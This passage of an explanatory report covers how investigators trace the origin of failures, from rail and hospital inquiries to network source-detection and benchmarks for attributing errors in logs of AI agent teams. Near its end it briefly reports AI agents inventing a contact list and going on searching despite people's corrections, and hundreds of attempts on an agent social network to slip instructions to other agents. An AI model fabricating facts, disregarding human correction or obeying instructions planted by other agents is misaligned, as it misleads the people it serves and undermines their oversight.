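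Another method was AcciMap, from Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). The analyst charts decisions and their consequences on six levels, from government at the top to equipment at the bottom. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the remaining method, STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first maps who controls whom, what limits each controller was meant to enforce and what information each received, and then works out why the control failed.

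| Method | What it brought out at Grayrigg | What it missed or left vague |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss cheese model | A few individual mistakes, many weak safeguards, and the influence on both of how Network Rail, the track's owner, managed maintenance | Who belonged to the system, and how missing feedback affected managers |
| AcciMap | Managers' decisions and the circumstances in which they made them | The role of government, and most of the missing feedback |
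| STAMP | Who was responsible for what, and failures of training and communication between them | Whether Network Rail's reorganisations had raised the risk over time |

All three analyses led back to the failed bars, the missed inspection and the management of maintenance, but they differed in what the analyst had to record. For the STAMP analysis, Underwood and Waterson had to record that Network Rail was responsible for the points and a different company for the condition of the train. Either of the other charts can include an event without showing which company was responsible for it. This is a good reason to prefer STAMP for a failure that crosses several companies. But the STAMP analysis took about twice as long as the Swiss cheese analysis, and its results do not fit on one diagram. Underwood and Waterson thought the Swiss cheese version might better suit working investigators, who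 are under pressure to finish.

Their comparison probably understates how much the choice of method matters, because all three analyses used the same finished report. AcciMap's top level stayed empty because the RAIB's report did not cover government. An investigator who had used AcciMap from the start would have seen the gap while there was still time to ask about government's role. The study also can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst, because Underwood did two of the analyses and Waterson did the AcciMap. They settled disagreements by discussion. They judged AcciMap less reliable than the other two methods, but did not test whether two people using the same method separately would agree.

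### What investigators look for

In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel studied eight accident investigation manuals. All eight were based on a model in which accidents result from converging chains of cause and effect, and they generally directed investigators to look at people, technology, organisation and information. The paper concludes that the causes investigators find reflect the model of accidents they began with.

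A manual shows only what investigators are supposed to do. For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), the same group later interviewed 22 Swedish investigators from several fields. Ideally, an investigation identifies the causes and its recommendations address them. The investigators described a wide range of practical constraints that led them away from this ideal, and many investigations stopped at causes for which a remedy was already available. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, adds that staff were scarce and that investigators made too little use of existing risk analyses and audits. Both studies cover only Sweden and rely on what investigators noticed about their own work and were willing to report.

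If methods and mandates affect the result, different bodies investigating the same event should report different causes. In *One event, three investigations*, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) looked for such differences in investigations of a patient's death at a Swedish university hospital in October 2010. The patient was recovering from heart surgery, and doctors arranged a move to another intensive care unit for the night because beds were short. A nurse later found the patient lifeless. Staff said they had noticed no alarms, but the heart monitor's files showed that someone had silenced four serious ones.

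The hospital investigated for four months and wrote 14 pages. The health regulator took 24 months and wrote 18. The national accident authority, which normally investigates events such as air and rail accidents, took 33 months and wrote 81. Yet all three blamed largely the same things: a hurried handover, unclear responsibility for patients in borrowed beds, and the way staff used the monitor. The causes in the hospital's and the accident authority's reports all arose inside the hospital, during roughly the last six hours of the patient's life. Wrigstad and colleagues thought the investigators could have asked why beds were short, or whether anyone could be expected to master a monitor with a 366-page manual. Staff had filed 17 reports about heart monitoring in that unit between 2006 and 2012.

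The three bodies' agreement on the cause is evidence against the idea that each body finds the cause that suits it, which the disagreeing inquiries into the Italian blackout seemed to support. It is weaker evidence that the shared answer was right, because the regulator mainly reviewed the hospital's investigation, and the hospital's report may have influenced the accident authority too. All three also assumed that the death resulted from a departure from proper procedure. Their different mandates affected what they recommended rather than the cause they reported. The hospital proposed changes to its own routines, while the accident authority, which by law can make recommendations only to regulators, told the regulator to make sure the hospital had a safety management system.

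### Where the search stops

Every cause has earlier causes, so an analyst who works backwards from an accident needs a rule for when to stop. Jens Rasmussen pointed out that this stop rule is usually unstated. Analysts tend to stop at an event that is abnormal but familiar, and for which they know a remedy. They also have to stop when they run out of information. Rasmussen warned that when the rule is unstated, the cause they find depends on what their profession is discussing at the time. Investigators mostly found technical faults in one period and human error in a later one.

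In the cold store example, the rule can lead investigators to different root causes for the same night's events. Cedar's engineer works back from the warm room to the stopped compressors and then to a command from Birch, whose records she can't see. She stops there because she knows that a thermostat would have overruled the command, and she knows where to buy one. Birch's programmer stops at the unread flag, a familiar kind of bug with an easy fix. A food-safety inspector stops at the lack of any requirement for independent thermostats. All three have reasoned correctly, but nothing has prompted them to look at why Alder takes its feed down for three hours every week.

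An investigation has to stop somewhere, and a cause that someone can fix is more useful to a manager who has to act next week. But if investigators stop there, causes without a known remedy don't get recorded. If thirty inquiries each stop at a missed inspection, nobody will learn that twenty of the inspectors were covering for absent colleagues. Investigators could reduce this loss by stating where they stopped and why. Amazon's summary of its 2025 outage did not do this, so a reader can't tell whether its engineers failed to find the reason for the first delay or chose to leave it out.

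### Knowing how the story ended

An investigator also knows how the events turned out, which the people involved did not. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested the effect of this knowledge in 1975. He gave several hundred Israeli students a 150-word description of a real event, such as the 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome. Each of four other groups read that a different outcome had happened, so most of these groups received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

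Fischhoff compared students who had been told an outcome with students who had not, across four events and six versions of the experiment. In all 24 comparisons, the students who had been told the outcome gave it a higher average probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave much more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after defeats than did students who read that the Gurkhas had won. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average difference was still 9.2 points.

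Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 papers on it, in fields including medical diagnosis and labour disputes. Direct repetitions of the original study are rarer, and their results are mixed. FORRT's page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.6 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, by Seda and colleagues (2025), repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although an exploratory analysis of all the comparisons together gave a small effect of 0.12. The third entry, from 2024, also reports a failed replication, but in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues, so it may describe the same data.

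People may also be able to correct for the bias better than Fischhoff's students did. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people first judged an outcome in hindsight and gave it an average probability of 59%. When they were then asked to judge it as if they did not know what had happened, the average fell to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. An investigator could also make both judgements and compare them.

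None of these people were investigators with months to study the records, so the size of the effect in a real inquiry is unknown. In such an inquiry, the change in which facts seem relevant probably matters more than the ten-point change in probability. After the food has spoiled, Birch's failure to read Alder's flag looks like an obvious danger. The week before, it may have been one of three hundred known mismatches on a list that two programmers were working through. Whether they were careless depends on how the flag compared with the other 299 mismatches, and an outsider can judge that only from Birch's records.

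### Whether root causes exist

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that naming a root cause after an accident is fundamentally wrong. Hazardous systems have many layers of defence, so a single fault seldom gets through them all. A disaster needs several faults at once, none of which would be enough alone. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) had described the causes of several disasters in much the same way, as "each one necessary but singly insufficient". If every factor was necessary, an investigator can't identify one as the root cause just by showing that the accident wouldn't have happened without it.

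Leveson reaches a similar conclusion by questioning explanations based on a chain of events. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* discusses the crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots intended to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, and one of them entered the letter R into the flight computer. In the computer, R stood for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but there are several explanations for why one led to the other. The pilots did not check the new course. The chart used R for Rozo, but the computer did not. The airline had not trained its pilots to expect such differences, and the company that supplied the navigation data had not warned the airline about them. Each explanation suggests that a different organisation was responsible, and the sequence of events gives no reason to prefer any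 of them.

Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) also includes loops among the forms causes can take. In a loop, such as the one between sales and trading volume in the flash crash, no event comes first, so none can be called the root cause. Investigators can identify what triggered the loop, but the trigger does not explain why the disturbance grew.

The usual defence of root causes is practical. An inquiry has limited influence and its readers have limited money, so a list of forty factors in no particular order may lead to no changes at all. Defenders can also point to transport, where official investigators have named causes for decades and accidents have become rarer. Cope (2018), in *Role of accident investigation at a time of improving railway safety*, makes this case for the RAIB. In the five years before it began work in October 2005, four train accidents on Britain's main lines each killed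 several people. From then until Cope wrote in 2018, there were none. (The next was at Carmont, in Scotland, where a derailment killed three people in August 2020.)

Luck probably doesn't explain all of this improvement. At the earlier rate, Britain would have expected about ten such accidents in the RAIB's first twelve and a half years, and the probability of having none would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. But Britain created the RAIB after a bad run of accidents, so the earlier rate overstates the normal one. If the normal rate was a quarter of that, the probability of none rises to 8%. The railway was also changing in other ways. Network Rail had taken over the tracks in 2002, and by the end of 2003 the industry had fitted equipment at thousands of signals to stop trains that passed them at red. Cope's figures are consistent with investigations preventing accidents, but they can't show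 how many. Dien, in *Accident investigation*, notes that safety results elsewhere had been roughly flat for several years, and that some specialists would rather study everyday work than accidents.

The railway's record is weak evidence that accidents have a single root cause, because the RAIB does not look for one. At Grayrigg it named three factors that had combined, along with several underlying ones in how Network Rail managed its points. America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a better test, because the law requires it to determine a "probable cause". When an Asiana Airlines jet crashed while landing at San Francisco in 2013, the NTSB's probable cause consisted of four failings by the crew. It listed the complexity of the aircraft's automatic controls, and the manufacturer's poor explanation of them, only as contributing factors.

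The safety researcher Johan Bergström criticises that report in a talk transcribed by Adaptive Capacity Labs, using it to illustrate three traps for investigators: counterfactual reasoning, normative language and mechanistic reasoning. Investigators need counterfactual reasoning to identify contributing factors, but it becomes a mistake when they treat it as an explanation. The aircraft would have landed safely if the pilots had watched their airspeed, but this does not explain why trained pilots stopped watching it.

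Cook and Leveson are right about the facts, and investigators lose little by accepting this. They can still list the factors that made a difference, recommend what to fix first, and give their reasons, such as cost or the number of other accidents the same factor could cause. Readers who disagree with the priorities can still use the findings.

### When the causes belong to different companies

Choosing a root cause matters more when the choice decides which company pays. On 4 February 1997 a goods train derailed at Bexley, in south-east London, seriously injuring four people. According to Engineering X's *Bexley train crash*, the accident had three immediate causes, including rotten timber under the track, and probably would not have happened without all three. The Health and Safety Executive investigated, then prosecuted the track's owner, its maintenance contractor and the train operator.

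Some countries separate accident investigation from prosecution to make companies less wary of investigators. The RAIB can demand evidence but does not prosecute or assign blame. After Grayrigg, the Office of Rail Regulation and the courts handled the punishment, and Network Rail received the largest fine since that regulator was set up. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, but American law bars the use of its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Companies still fear liability despite these protections, because the facts an inquiry uncovers can lead a claimant's lawyers to relevant documents.

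Companies also investigate themselves, often through their lawyers. Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, may then keep the findings secret, though this protection is uncertain. In 2019 a hacker stole the data of about 100 million customers and applicants from the American bank Capital One, and the bank's lawyers arranged for the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the people suing it, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. Because of this ruling, companies may ask their investigators to write less down. The owners of other systems involved in a failure may therefore lack a full account of it, either because the report is privileged or because no full report was written.

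An investigator that can't compel owners to provide evidence will get most of it from those who expect the findings to favour them. Missing evidence can delay the findings, as refusals did after the Spanish blackout, and it can also change the cause reported. Analysts stop where their information runs out, so an owner that withholds its records can shift the reported cause to a neighbour's system. In the cold store example, if Birch refuses to share its program, an inquiry can follow the failure forward from Alder's old price and backward from Cedar's warm room, but it can't find the unread flag. The published cause would then probably be Alder's maintenance or Cedar's missing thermostat.

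An investigator's power to demand evidence is of little use if the government can end the inquiry. In 2025 the administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were examining how Chinese hackers had broken into several American telephone companies. The case suited an outside body because each company could see only its own network, but the board never published a report on it. A presidential order had created the board and the Department of Homeland Security appointed its members, so the administration could remove them without asking Congress.

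## Experiments in locating the origin of a failure

Finding a root cause requires reasoning backwards from the systems that failed to the place where the failure began. Researchers have measured how well this works, first in mathematical models of things that spread through networks and more recently in teams of AI agents. Unlike investigators of blackouts and crashes, these researchers know the right answer, or have at least agreed on one, so they can count how often a method finds it.

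### Guessing the source from a map

In *Rumors in a Network*, Shah and Zaman (2009) studied how well the origin of a rumour can be found from a map of who is connected to whom and a list of who has heard it. They suggested that the same model could describe computer viruses and power failures. When the model is applied to failures, one system fails first, each failed system brings down its neighbours after random delays, and nothing recovers. The investigator has no record of when each system failed.

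The simplest network is a line. Suppose five adjacent systems on it have failed, and each failure after the first extended the failed group by one system, to the left or right with equal probability. This gives 16 equally likely sequences.

| Where the failure began | Sequences | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First system in the row | 1 | 6% |
| Second | 4 | 25% |
| Third | 6 | 38% |
| Fourth | 4 | 25% |
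| Fifth | 1 | 6% |

The best guess is the middle system, which is right with probability 6/16. So the best guess is usually wrong, even though the list of failures is complete and the investigator has made no mistake. With 21 failures in a row, the middle is still the best guess but is right only about 18% of the time. Dong, Zhang and Tan (2013), in *Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects*, give the general formula. For an odd number n of failures, the probability is

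C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. It falls towards zero as the row grows.

Branching networks provide more information about where a failure began. In a network without loops where every system has the same number of neighbours, all possible orders of failure are equally likely, so the best guess is the system that could have started the most orders. Suppose A is connected to B, C and D, B is also connected to E, and all five have failed. If A failed first, the other four could have followed in 12 different orders, since the only restriction is that B must fail before E. There are 8 possible orders starting from B, 3 each from C and D, and 2 from E. The probability that A is the source is therefore 12/28, or 43%.

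If every system has three neighbours, the best guess at the origin is right 40% of the time on average after five failures and 29% after 21, and this figure stays above 25% however far the failure spreads. Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, showed that the long-run figure rises with the number of neighbours, but never above about 31%. The chance of a correct guess can't exceed 50% once two systems have failed, because the first two are neighbours with the same number of other connections, and nothing afterwards depends on which failed first.

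*On the Distance Between the Rumor Source and Its Optimal Estimate* (2019) found that in networks of this regular kind, the true source is very probably within three links of the best guess. That may be accurate enough for a company searching its own equipment, but in a chain like the one from Alder to Cedar, a guess that is off by one link identifies the wrong company.

Real networks have loops, which make the source harder to find. Shah and Zaman simulated a rumour spreading on a map of the American power grid until it had reached 400 of the 4,941 nodes. Their method picked the exact source in 3% of the simulations. That is about 12 times the success rate of choosing one of the 400 at random, but still too low to justify blaming anyone.

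Outside knowledge that narrows the list of suspects can help much more than a better method. Dong and colleagues calculated that if each system has three neighbours and only two adjacent suspects remain, the best guess is right at least 75% of the time, however far the failure has spread. If the suspects are two links apart, the long-run figure rises to about 89%. A change log showing that only two companies had altered anything on the day of the failure could therefore be more useful than a complete list of what failed.

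### A few observers with clocks

*Locating the Source of Diffusion in Large-Scale Networks* (Pinto, Thiran and Vetterli, 2012) examines how to find where a disturbance started using records from only a few nodes, called observers. Each observer records when the disturbance arrived and which neighbour it came from.

The difference between two arrival times can locate a failure's origin even when nobody knows when the failure started. In an invented example, eleven systems numbered 0 to 10 stand in a row, with observers at the two ends. A failure takes about a minute to cross each link. If it reaches system 10 four minutes after it reaches system 0, it crossed four more links to get there, so it started at system 3, which is three links from system 0 and seven from system 10.

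If the delay on each link varies with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, this calculation finds the exact source about 79% of the time. Without timing data, the best guess for a line of eleven failed systems is right only 25% of the time. But if the two observers' clocks differ by two minutes, the estimate shifts by one system.

Pinto and colleagues simulated several kinds of network with 100 nodes and counted how many observers they needed to find the source 90% of the time. The share ranged from 4% to 49% of the nodes. It was lowest in a network with a few very well-connected hubs, when they placed the observers on those hubs. With random placement in the same network, they needed 25%.

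When a failure involves systems with several owners, investigators can seldom choose which nodes to observe. *Observer Placement for Source Localization* (2016) notes that some nodes may be unable or unwilling to report their state. If the unwilling owner controls a hub, the investigator loses much more information than one would expect from the number of missing records.

Pinto and colleagues also tested their method on a cholera outbreak in South Africa in 2000. Using daily case reports from a random 20% of the communities in a river basin, their estimates were, on average, within four links of the first community known to have the disease. They noted that this community may not have been the true source, because cases take time to appear and be reported.

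Some failures are impossible to locate with the records available. Zhan, Ke and colleagues (2026), in their review *Source Detection in Complex Networks*, distinguish these cases from those where the method is too weak. If two possible sources would have produced the same records, no method can tell them apart, and an investigator should report both or give a probability for each. A different kind of record might still separate them. Zhan and colleagues also warn that where systems can recover, an investigator who searches only among those still affected may exclude the true source. An investigator could easily have made this mistake at 5 a.m. during the Amazon outage, when EC2 was still recovering but DynamoDB, where the trouble had started, had been working again for more than two hours.

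### Failures that skip over the wiring map

All these methods need a map of the routes a failure can take. Pinto and colleagues acknowledged that cholera travels with people as well as with water, and nobody had reliably mapped how people moved. In a power grid, even an accurate map of the wiring can be the wrong map for tracing a failure.

*Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) gives the example of the blackout in the western United States on 2 July 1996, when the sequence of failures jumped hundreds of kilometres at several points. When a line disconnects, its power can overload a distant line that was already near its limit, while the lines next to the disconnected one stay in service. A method that assumes failures pass from neighbour to neighbour can then search the wrong region. Shah and Zaman's 3% came from a simulated rumour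 that moved along the grid's wires, so it may well be too optimistic for a real blackout.

Hines and colleagues propose a different map, called an influence graph, which links two components if the failure of one tends to lead to the failure of the other. To build one for a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers, they simulated the loss of every possible pair, almost 4.2 million cases. Only 3,170 of these caused any further failure. They divided each cascade into generations at least 30 seconds apart, then estimated how many failures each component tended to cause in the next generation, and in which components. Most components caused none, while a few caused far more than average. On this graph cascades do pass from neighbour to neighbour, but the neighbours may be geographically far apart.

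The graph was designed to predict cascades and to find the components most worth strengthening. An investigator could also try to follow it backwards, from a failed line to the lines most likely to have caused it to fail. But the graph for the Polish grid describes a single winter peak, and another pattern of demand could produce different links. Building such a graph also requires a trustworthy simulation of the entire system. If the system has several owners, each has to supply details of its equipment before the failure happens. After the Spanish blackout, some owners were slow to supply such details even to an official inquiry.

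### Failed teams of AI agents

A log from a team of AI agents usually lists the steps in order, but it is harder to tell which steps were mistakes, because a false sentence can look just like a true one. The spreading models don't have this difficulty, since in them a system has either failed or not.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the dataset that became the starting point for most later work. It contains 184 logs in which teams of agents failed to answer a question, often one that required searching the web. The logs come from 127 systems. One is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and an algorithm assembled the other 126 to suit particular questions.

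Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure. In the first round, each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same agent and step. In one method, the model read the whole log at once. In another, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In a third, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that it judged to contain the mistake. The best scores were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On Magentic-One's logs, the best step score was below 9%.

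Tracing where information came from isn't enough to locate an error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a log in which a team of agents had to find which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly found Honolulu and Braintree, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Tracing that answer back through everything it depended on leads to both the program and the agent, but doesn't show which of them was wrong.

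Guo and colleagues therefore had a model examine selected handoffs between steps and judge whether the receiving agent had introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. They tested this on 1,228 failed runs. Giving the model only the dependencies between steps produced mixed results. Adding the judgements about handoffs raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four groups of logs where they measured the effect separately. The complete method beat reading the whole log at once by 2.2 to 11.1 points.

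### What missing records cost

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. If an agent gives a wrong figure, it may have misread a page or copied an error from it, and its output is the same either way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When logs a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone.

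Their own dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with much fuller traces. The failures come from Magentic-One, from teams that an algorithm assembled, and from SWE-Agent, a single software-repair agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. Chen and colleagues placed a recording program between the agents and their language model. For every step, the trace includes the instructions and messages the agent received, what it wrote, and what its tools returned. It also describes how the system was built. Each failure comes with a working copy of the system that researchers can rerun.

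Three experienced developers labelled each failure with its decisive step, which TraceElephant defines as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. A mistake is not yet decisive if a later component is meant to check for it and could still correct it. If that component misses the mistake, the label goes to the component's step instead.

Before the annotators discussed the difficult cases, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These figures are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues say they divided the failures among the three annotators in the first round, but don't say how many failures more than one person labelled. All three eventually agreed on every label, but only after discussion, which may have persuaded some of them to give up a reasonable alternative.

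In the main tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to find the agent and step labelled as the origin of each failure. It could look up the input and output of any step before answering, and it had the correct answer to the original task or, for software repairs, a list of the failed tests. It found the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Without the correct answer, the figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

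Early mistakes were much harder to find than late ones in Magentic-One's traces. The model found the decisive step 8% of the time when it was in the first third of the trace, 19% when it was in the middle third, and 52% when it was in the last. Most of the decisive steps came early. An early planning mistake may do no visible harm until much later, when the log is full of other problems.

Chen and colleagues then withheld parts of the traces from the same model.

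| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No description of the system | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs to the agents | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Without the inputs, the model found the right step in roughly 25 fewer of the 220 failures. Finding the right agent was less sensitive to missing information, probably because an agent's role often gives it away even when the exact step is unclear. (Chen and colleagues' headline figure, a 76% improvement from full traces, is the rise from 0.17 to 0.30.)

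The test resembles an investigation in which the investigator knows what each company's system did but not what it received. In the cold store example, a list of Birch's commands would show that the compressors turned off and stayed off, but not the old price or the unread flag.

But withholding the inputs removed the same kind of record from every agent, whereas a company that refuses to cooperate withholds everything its own system recorded. The real situation could be easier to investigate, because the other companies' traces are still complete. It could also be harder. A model can often reconstruct missing inputs, because what one agent received is often what another wrote, but a gap covering one company's entire system is harder to fill.

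The agents also had no reason to hide anything. In a real inquiry, the missing records are more likely to belong to an owner who expects blame, or they may never have existed, as some owners said of their fault recordings in Spain. The annotators had the full traces when they decided the right answer, but when a real owner refuses to share records, nobody has a complete trace to check the investigator's conclusion against.

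A closer experiment would delete all of one agent's records, first for agents that caused the failure and then for agents that did not. It could show how often blame shifts to a neighbouring agent, which would matter more to the companies involved than a drop in average accuracy.

### Re-running a failure

A researcher with a working copy of the system can test an explanation of a failure by changing something and seeing what happens. In TraceElephant, a model first selects up to three steps that may have caused the failure. The system runs again up to each of these steps, where the researchers' software changes the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected mistake. The model then checks whether the next three steps go as they should.

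This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct answers across 220 failures, and raised agent accuracy by less than one percentage point. The gain may be small partly because the test stops after three steps. Chen and colleagues chose that limit because many of the tasks had failed for reasons built into the system's design, so correcting one step might not have led to success, and because longer runs contained more random variation. Since it stops early, the test can show that a step improved after the change, but not that the change would have prevented the failure.

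*DoVer* (2025) splits a log into separate attempts at the task, proposes an explanation for each, edits the suspect step, and checks whether the new run succeeds or at least makes more progress. This is much closer to the counterfactual test that investigators apply in their heads.

A failure is easiest to re-run when one organisation owns all the systems involved. Chen and colleagues could restart every agent, change any input and repeat the run. The panel that investigated the Spanish blackout had to rely on simulations. An investigator could replay a failure between several companies' agents only if each company had kept a copy of its agent as it was at the time, including the model version, and let the investigator run it.

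### Newer models

By October 2026, newer models had greatly improved on the original Who&When scores. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic could find the step responsible for a failure, using short logs that average 9 steps and long logs from Magentic-One that average 29.

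| Model | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |

OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models by December, so the current best scores may be higher. The ranking on long logs means little because the test seems to have used only 28 of them (every score is a multiple of 1/28), which would put the best and worst models four logs apart. The improvement since 2025 is too large for the small sample to explain. Opus 5 also named the right agent in 82% of the long logs. New methods keep appearing too, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy of the methods it compares on both kinds of log, though its step scores are still well below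 its agent scores.

Zheng and colleagues mainly tested whether models contain information about the responsible step that their answers do not use. They studied seven small open models of at most 7 billion parameters. For each, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and scores how likely each step is to be a mistake. When asked directly, the largest model, Qwen 7B, found the right step in at most 14% of the short logs, while its probe found it in 48%.

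They then changed the models themselves, with a technique they call grafting. Some parts of a model attended mostly to the faulty step, while others had the most influence on the model's answer. Grafting feeds the first group's choice into the second group's output. It gave higher step accuracy than the best prompt for all seven models on both kinds of log, although agent accuracy sometimes fell.

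Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had the necessary information but did not express it. The probe results alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the probes were trained on logs with the right step labelled, and the models answering directly were not. A probe might have learned, for example, that mistakes tend to come at certain points in a log. The probe's score of 48% is also slightly higher than Opus 4.8's on the same logs, which is a reason to be a little suspicious. Zheng and colleagues do not report a comparison with a classifier that uses only each step's position and its agent's name, which would be useful. Grafting also used labelled logs, to choose which parts of the model to connect.

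### Whether one step is the right answer

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct step. This assumption is doubtful when a later checker could have caught the error.

Suppose a team of agents is writing a travel plan. At step 3 a researcher gives the wrong closing date for a museum. At step 5 a verifier approves it. At step 7 a writer sends the plan to the customer. If the researcher had given the right date or the verifier had noticed the wrong one, the plan would have been correct.

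Under Who&When's rule, the failure originates with the researcher, who made the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, assuming that the later steps then adjust accordingly. Under TraceElephant's rule, it originates with the verifier, because the mistake could still have been corrected until step 5. A method that answers "step 3" would be right under Who&When's rule but wrong under TraceElephant's. According to *DCFA* (2026), the task in another dataset is to find mistakes that set off a cascade of further errors, and in yet another it is to find every error in the log.

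Neither rule works without human judgement. Who&When's definition adjusts the actions after the corrected mistake "to ensure correctness". If this means removing every later mistake too, correcting almost any early mistake would lead to success, even a harmless one. The annotators avoid this problem by judging which mistakes were serious, which Zhang and colleagues admit can be subjective.

TraceElephant's formal definition requires every possible continuation after the blamed step to fail. Applied literally, this would often shift the blame to the last few steps, because the writer might happen to look up the museum and notice the error. Annotators instead have to consider which corrections they could reasonably expect from each component, given its role.

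The blame therefore depends on the team's design. Without a verifier, TraceElephant's rule would probably select the researcher, who did the same thing in both cases. If the agents belonged to different companies, contracts would define many of the roles, so changing a contract could change who is blamed, as in the cold store example. A company could shift blame onto its customers by giving them a duty to check its output.

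Some answers that these tests count as wrong may therefore be reasonable. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for individual steps as costly and often ambiguous. A fairer test would let a method name several steps and give each a probability, as Zhan and colleagues recommend for networks. The museum log would then have two acceptable answers, and a method would lose marks only if it missed both.

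DoVer tests repairs, which makes agreement on a label less important, because an explanation can be useful if the repair it suggests works. But DoVer also points out that many failures have more than one workable repair. In those cases, testing repairs, like the counterfactual test, cannot settle which company should make the change.

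## Proposals for tracing failures between organisations' AI agents

When a failure involves several companies' AI agents, each company holds only part of the trace, and the parts may not fit together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines what it would take to join them. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and the government published it on 10 August 2026. The department (2026) acknowledges in its summary that none of the failures discussed is entirely new. With AI agents, they happen faster and on a larger scale, and people have fewer chances to catch them.

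### Three settings

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much authority the agents' owners share. An investigator has less power in each successive row of this table.

| Setting | Who sets the rules | What one company's investigator can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | All the records, and the agents themselves |
| Several organisations share agreed rules | The participants together, or a platform such as a marketplace | The company's own records, and whatever the rules oblige others to hand over |
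| No common authority | Nobody | The company's own records, and whatever strangers volunteer |

Even a single owner can fail to find the cause of a failure. The record may be incomplete, or the decisive step may be hard to recognise in a complete one. Sometimes there is no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing programs. The programs could not communicate directly, and each price rise could have looked proper on its own. Reid and colleagues think better record-keeping can solve the problem wherever a decisive step exists. That seems optimistic, since language models often miss the decisive step even in complete records.

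When companies work under rules they have agreed on, one company still can't inspect its partners' agents or undo a deal on its own, but the rules can require everyone to keep compatible records. Where there is no common authority, nobody can make a stranger's agent identify itself, so an agent can break a promise and come back under a new name.

A company may also be in a more open setting than it realises. If it builds a service for human customers and one of them sends an agent instead, the company is dealing with an agent whose records it can't see.

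### What has happened so far

The dangers of interaction between different companies' agents are still mostly predictions. Reid and colleagues consulted people at insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found in mid-2026 that companies rarely designed agents to coordinate with one another. Agents that dealt with outsiders mostly had narrow jobs, such as extracting data from documents. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are people.

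The publicly documented failures are only partly relevant. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents built on several companies' models share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, searching for the list, created an empty file with its name, which the rest took as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching, although people repeatedly told them the list did not exist. This is good evidence that agents can spread an error, but one organisation ran the experiment, so it did not have to ask other owners for records.

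The agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have many different owners. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 attempts there in 72 hours to slip instructions to other agents, though the figure does not show how many agents obeyed. Tracing those responsible could have been difficult, because security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

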